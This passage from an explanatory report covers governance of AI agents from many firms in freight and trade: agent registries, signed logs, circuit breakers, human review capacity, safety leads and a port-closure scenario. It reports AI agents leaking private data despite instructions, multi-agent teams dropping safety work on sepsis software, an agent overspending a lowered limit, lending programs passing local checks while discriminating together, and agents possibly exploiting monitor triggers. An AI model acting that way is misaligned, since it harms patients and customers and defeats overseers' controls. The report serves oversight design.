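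A federated arrangement needs both an agreement and shared infrastructure. The agreement sets out what members owe one another, who pays for damage and how they settle disputes. The infrastructure carries the agents' messages and enforces some of the rules automatically. For example, a message format can require every booking to include a deadline, but the agreement has to define "deadline", because one firm's agent may take it to mean arrival at the gate and another's may take it to mean the end of unloading.

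Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent in an open environment as potentially hostile. A company can give its own agent a narrow job with few tools, which is practical today but makes the agent less useful. It can also adopt voluntary standards with other companies, though much of the infrastructure required for these standards does not exist yet.

### Agent identity and shared logs

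A company cannot hold anyone to a booking unless it knows whose agent made it. Under federated governance, a shared registry can give each running agent its own identifier and link the agent to a company whose legal identity the registry has verified. Copies of the same agent need separate identifiers, because one copy may make a mistake that the others do not. Each company should also name a person who is accountable for the agent.

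Without the link to a verified company, one firm can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A dishonest carrier could register ten agents, have nine of them praise the tenth, and so appear to have a good reputation. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

A federation can refuse to admit unregistered agents, but nobody can require registration in an open environment. Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could issue them. Cancelling a credential is difficult when there is no central record of who relies on it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

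In the shared logs, each company records what its own agents do, using the same identifiers as the other companies, and adds a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. If washing powder goes missing between a warehouse and a truck, an investigator can compare the warehouse's record of releasing it with the carrier's record of collecting it.

A signature proves that a company stands by its record, but not that the record is true, so a carrier could still sign a false collection time. Even an accurate log may show no decisive mistake. In the medicines example, it would show three valid notices. Reid and colleagues say that responsibility for such harm lies with all the agents together, but leave open who should pay for it.

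### Agreed limits and pauses

Any company can cap its own agents' spending, as in the Beer Game. Limiting the use of a shared resource is harder, because a company that holds back alone leaves more for its rivals. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared system to enforce these limits by rationing the resource or charging for it. Members still have to agree on how to divide the resource. Equal shares of a busy loading yard would favour small firms, while shares based on past use would favour established ones.

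A clearance period gives a company time to cancel a deal before it becomes final. In one of the report's examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. A clearance period would let the buyer cancel the deal, and a second check just before the purchase would have prevented the mistake.

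The shared system can also impose a short delay between an agent's decision and its effect, which makes agents less likely to set off rapid reactions in one another. A circuit breaker monitors activity across all the members and responds in stages, from slowing the busiest agents to pausing all of them.

Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some of the triggers secret so that agents cannot exploit them. However, members cannot easily tell whether the operator is applying secret triggers fairly. Stock exchanges publish their triggers for trading halts, and even so the record of those halts is mixed.

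No operator can pause agents across several independent platforms. An operator that tried might face legal claims from the businesses it interrupted, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection the operator would have.

### Why people cannot approve every decision

Suppose the agents in a network make 100,000 decisions a day, and a person needs three minutes to review each one:

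100,000 × 3 minutes = 300,000 minutes = 5,000 hours

That takes 625 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing a random 1% of the decisions takes 50 hours a day, or about six people. But if a fault affects one decision in 10,000, the agents make ten faulty decisions a day, and the reviewers see one every ten days on average. By then, about 100 faulty decisions have gone through, and there is a 37% chance that the reviewers have seen none of them.

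Like the Singapore Consensus, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* would focus on risky or irreversible actions, and also on agents with wide powers. If 500 of the 100,000 decisions meet these criteria, reviewing those 500 takes 25 hours, or about a day's work for three people. Reviewing a small random sample of the rest would still be useful, since the software that sorts the decisions can also make mistakes.

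Reid and colleagues would set a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue grows too long, the company has to slow its agents or add staff. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, take away its tools or switch the work to manual. They should do some of the work themselves, as Bainbridge advised for plant operators. Each company can do all this for its own agents, but must work out for itself how much a reviewer can handle.

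### Naming someone responsible for safety

Agents can also fail to report a problem because it lies outside their own task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal mattered more.

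In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore cannot use a model's capability to predict how safely a team will behave.

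The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix it when they found that it missed patients. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they looked specifically for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and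 raised the share by about 32 percentage points.

An agreement that makes every company responsible for the safety of a network may therefore achieve little unless it also names someone to check the whole network. But the agents in this study worked towards a common goal inside one system, whereas no carrier would let a competitor's agent rewrite its bookings. A federation might give its safety lead a narrower power, such as holding new bookings and calling a named person at each company. The experiment did not test whether this narrower power would be enough.

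Responsibility can also get lost when a retailer's agent hires a broker's agent, which then hires a carrier's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that each handover make clear what authority and responsibility pass to the next agent.

### When every agent passes its own checks

A safety lead who reads only the results of each company's checks can still miss a serious problem. In a simulation of 200 lending programs, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, showed how this can happen. The researchers, who work at the bank Santander's AI lab, created two groups of applicants who were equally creditworthy. One group had shorter credit histories, so the programs were less certain about them and marked them down:

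score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

For example, two applicants might each have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.50, while the program's uncertainty is 0.30 for the one with the longer history and 0.65 for the other. If the program's caution is 0.3, their scores are 0.41 and 0.305. With a pass mark of 0.35, only the first gets a loan. Every program passed its check, which tested whether it treated applicants with equal scores equally.

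The programs became more cautious as they responded to a shared signal about losses. The difference in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, but no checks failed. In another version, a monitor tracked the difference across all the programs and reduced some programs' authority whenever it exceeded 5 points, which kept the difference at 5.2 points.

The programs followed simple rules, and the monitor could see the difference immediately, which would rarely be possible in practice. The researchers also did not estimate what the intervention would cost a bank. The simulation shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is.

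Something similar could happen in freight. If every carrier's agent charges extra for routes it has little data on, a new business in a remote town may get high quotes from all of them. As with tacit collusion, only someone with prices from all the carriers could see the pattern.

In a second simulation, a monitor that looked for unusual changes in the overall mix of decisions warned of violations a median of 65 steps ahead, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. However, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues designed the simulation so that the mix changed first. They also propose that only people should be able to increase an agent's authority, while a violation could reduce it immediately.

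### Joint testing and exit

Companies could find some of these problems in advance by testing their agents together. Under Reid and colleagues' proposal, the agreement would require members to take part in the tests, and the shared system would provide a test environment. Members could introduce faults such as delayed messages or false data and see whether the agents contained the damage. A company without access to such an environment can build stand-ins for the other firms' agents, but the test's reliability then depends on how accurately the company guesses what those agents are like.

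Joint tests quickly become expensive. If ten companies each want to test three versions of their agent, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. Results also go out of date, because a booking agent that works well among a handful of others may face dozens of competitors six months later. Reid and colleagues say that methods for testing such changing groups still need to be developed.

A company's last resort is to withdraw its agents. It can decide in advance when they should stop dealing with another firm, for example after a run of strange orders, and a platform can suspend a member's agents. The company also has to make sure that shutting down an agent stops any other agents it has started. Reid and colleagues give less attention to how the company would keep trading afterwards. Withdrawing does not cancel the trucks its agents have already booked, and a company without a manual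 fallback may be unable to withdraw.

### A port closes

Suppose 40 companies each have 50 containers on their way to a port that closes at 9 a.m. Their agents all use the same booking system. Two other ports, North and South, can each take 500 extra containers a day. South costs $150 more per container because the onward truck journey is longer, so every agent books North.

Using different AI models might not prevent this. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of over 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The similarity was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. In the port example, the agents could all choose North without making a mistake, since North is the best choice for any company acting alone.

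If all 2,000 containers go to North, the last one waits four days and the average wait is two days. If half go to South, the average wait falls to one day. If each day of delay costs $200 per container, splitting the containers saves $400,000 in delays and adds $150,000 in transport costs, for a net saving of $250,000.

| When | Control | Who acts | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | Joint test of a port closure | All members | Staff time and some disclosure of how agents behave |
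| 9:00 | Limit of 100 bookings an hour per company | Each company | No effect, because each agent books only 50 |
| 9:01 | 30-minute pause on new bookings | Shared system | Up to about $8,000 in delays |
| 9:05 | Call to a named duty manager | Shared system's operator | A trained person on call at all hours |
| 9:30 | Quota of 25 containers per company at each port | Duty manager | $150,000 in extra transport |
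| Following week | Comparison of signed logs | Investigator | Staff time and access to commercial data |

Without the pause, the agents might all switch to South once North filled up, then switch back when South became crowded. During the half-hour, the duty manager can let urgent medicines through and decide how to divide the remaining space. Members should agree on a default, such as equal quotas, in case the manager does not answer. Verified identities prevent a company from claiming four quotas by posing as four companies.

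The pause also has to be selective. If it were triggered on ten ordinary busy days a year, those false alarms could cost about $83,000. A closure that saved $250,000 would then have to happen about once every three years to cover that cost, before counting the duty manager's salary.

The quotas would not suit everyone. A company with frozen fish might pay extra for a place at North, while one with furniture might prefer to wait. Letting companies swap places would help, but the system would have to prevent agents from booking space just to resell it.

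### Google DeepMind's proposals for agent markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose putting agents in a market built for them, with controlled connections to the outside world. Their main concern is that many specialised agents could together match the full range of human abilities, even if no single agent could. Like Reid and colleagues, they recommend verified owners, tamper-proof records and circuit breakers, but they rely more heavily on financial incentives.

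Before taking on important work, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose a carrier's agent can gain $300 by abandoning a booked load for a better one, and the overseer catches half of such cases. The bond must then be more than $600 for abandoning loads to lose money on average. A carrier with 200 open bookings would have to set aside over $120,000, which would be easier for a large company than a small one.

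A small tax on each interaction could also discourage agents from flooding others with messages. At one cent per message, a negotiation of 50 messages would cost 50 cents, but an agent that sent a million messages to search for weaknesses would pay $10,000. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such taxes also have risks.

The hardest part is separating the market from the outside world. The researchers suggest that people check agents' actions before they affect anything outside the market, but concede that this may be impossible at high volumes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) makes a similar point and recommends setting guardrails in advance. Freight is hard to separate because a booking is worthless unless a truck moves. A closed market would be more useful for testing freight agents than for running daily deliveries.

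### Cost, secrecy, power and outsiders

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents themselves. If an agent costs $1 per load to run and monitoring adds another $1, it is still worthwhile if it saves $5 of labour per load, but not if it saves $1.50. Companies that skip monitoring can also undercut those that pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful companies charge more, but customers would have to value the certificates enough to pay. The certificates might also be weak evidence of safety, since a company can produce the required documents without controlling its agents any better.

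Commercial secrecy is a strong reason not to share everything, but many controls need only limited data. In the port example, the booking system needs to know how many containers each company has and where they are going, but not what customers pay. In a 2025 trial that Reid and colleagues describe, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

Agents may still reveal secrets by accident. Reid and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summary tasks, even though the researchers had told them to protect it. A safer design gives the agent placeholders instead of the real data, and separate software fills in only the details the recipient is allowed to see.

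The operator of the shared system would have a great deal of power. It could see every member's bookings, pause trade and suspend competitors. If the operator of the port system also owned a trucking company, it could give that company more places at North. Reid and colleagues treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants, which does not resolve the conflict of interest when the platform also writes the rules. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger that someone could capture the infrastructure, and call for a balance between central and decentralised oversight. Members could limit the operator's power by following NexTrust's advice to split the roles between organisations they can replace.

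Companies that stay outside the system may be the hardest problem. If ten of the 40 companies booked directly with North by phone, their 500 containers would take all the extra space on the first day while the members waited for the pause to end. Members would then have a reason to leave. The port could prevent this by accepting bookings only through the shared system, since every container must pass through its gates. A trucking market has no single point that all freight must pass through, so a government would probably have to make membership compulsory, and its rules might not apply to companies whose agents operate from another country.
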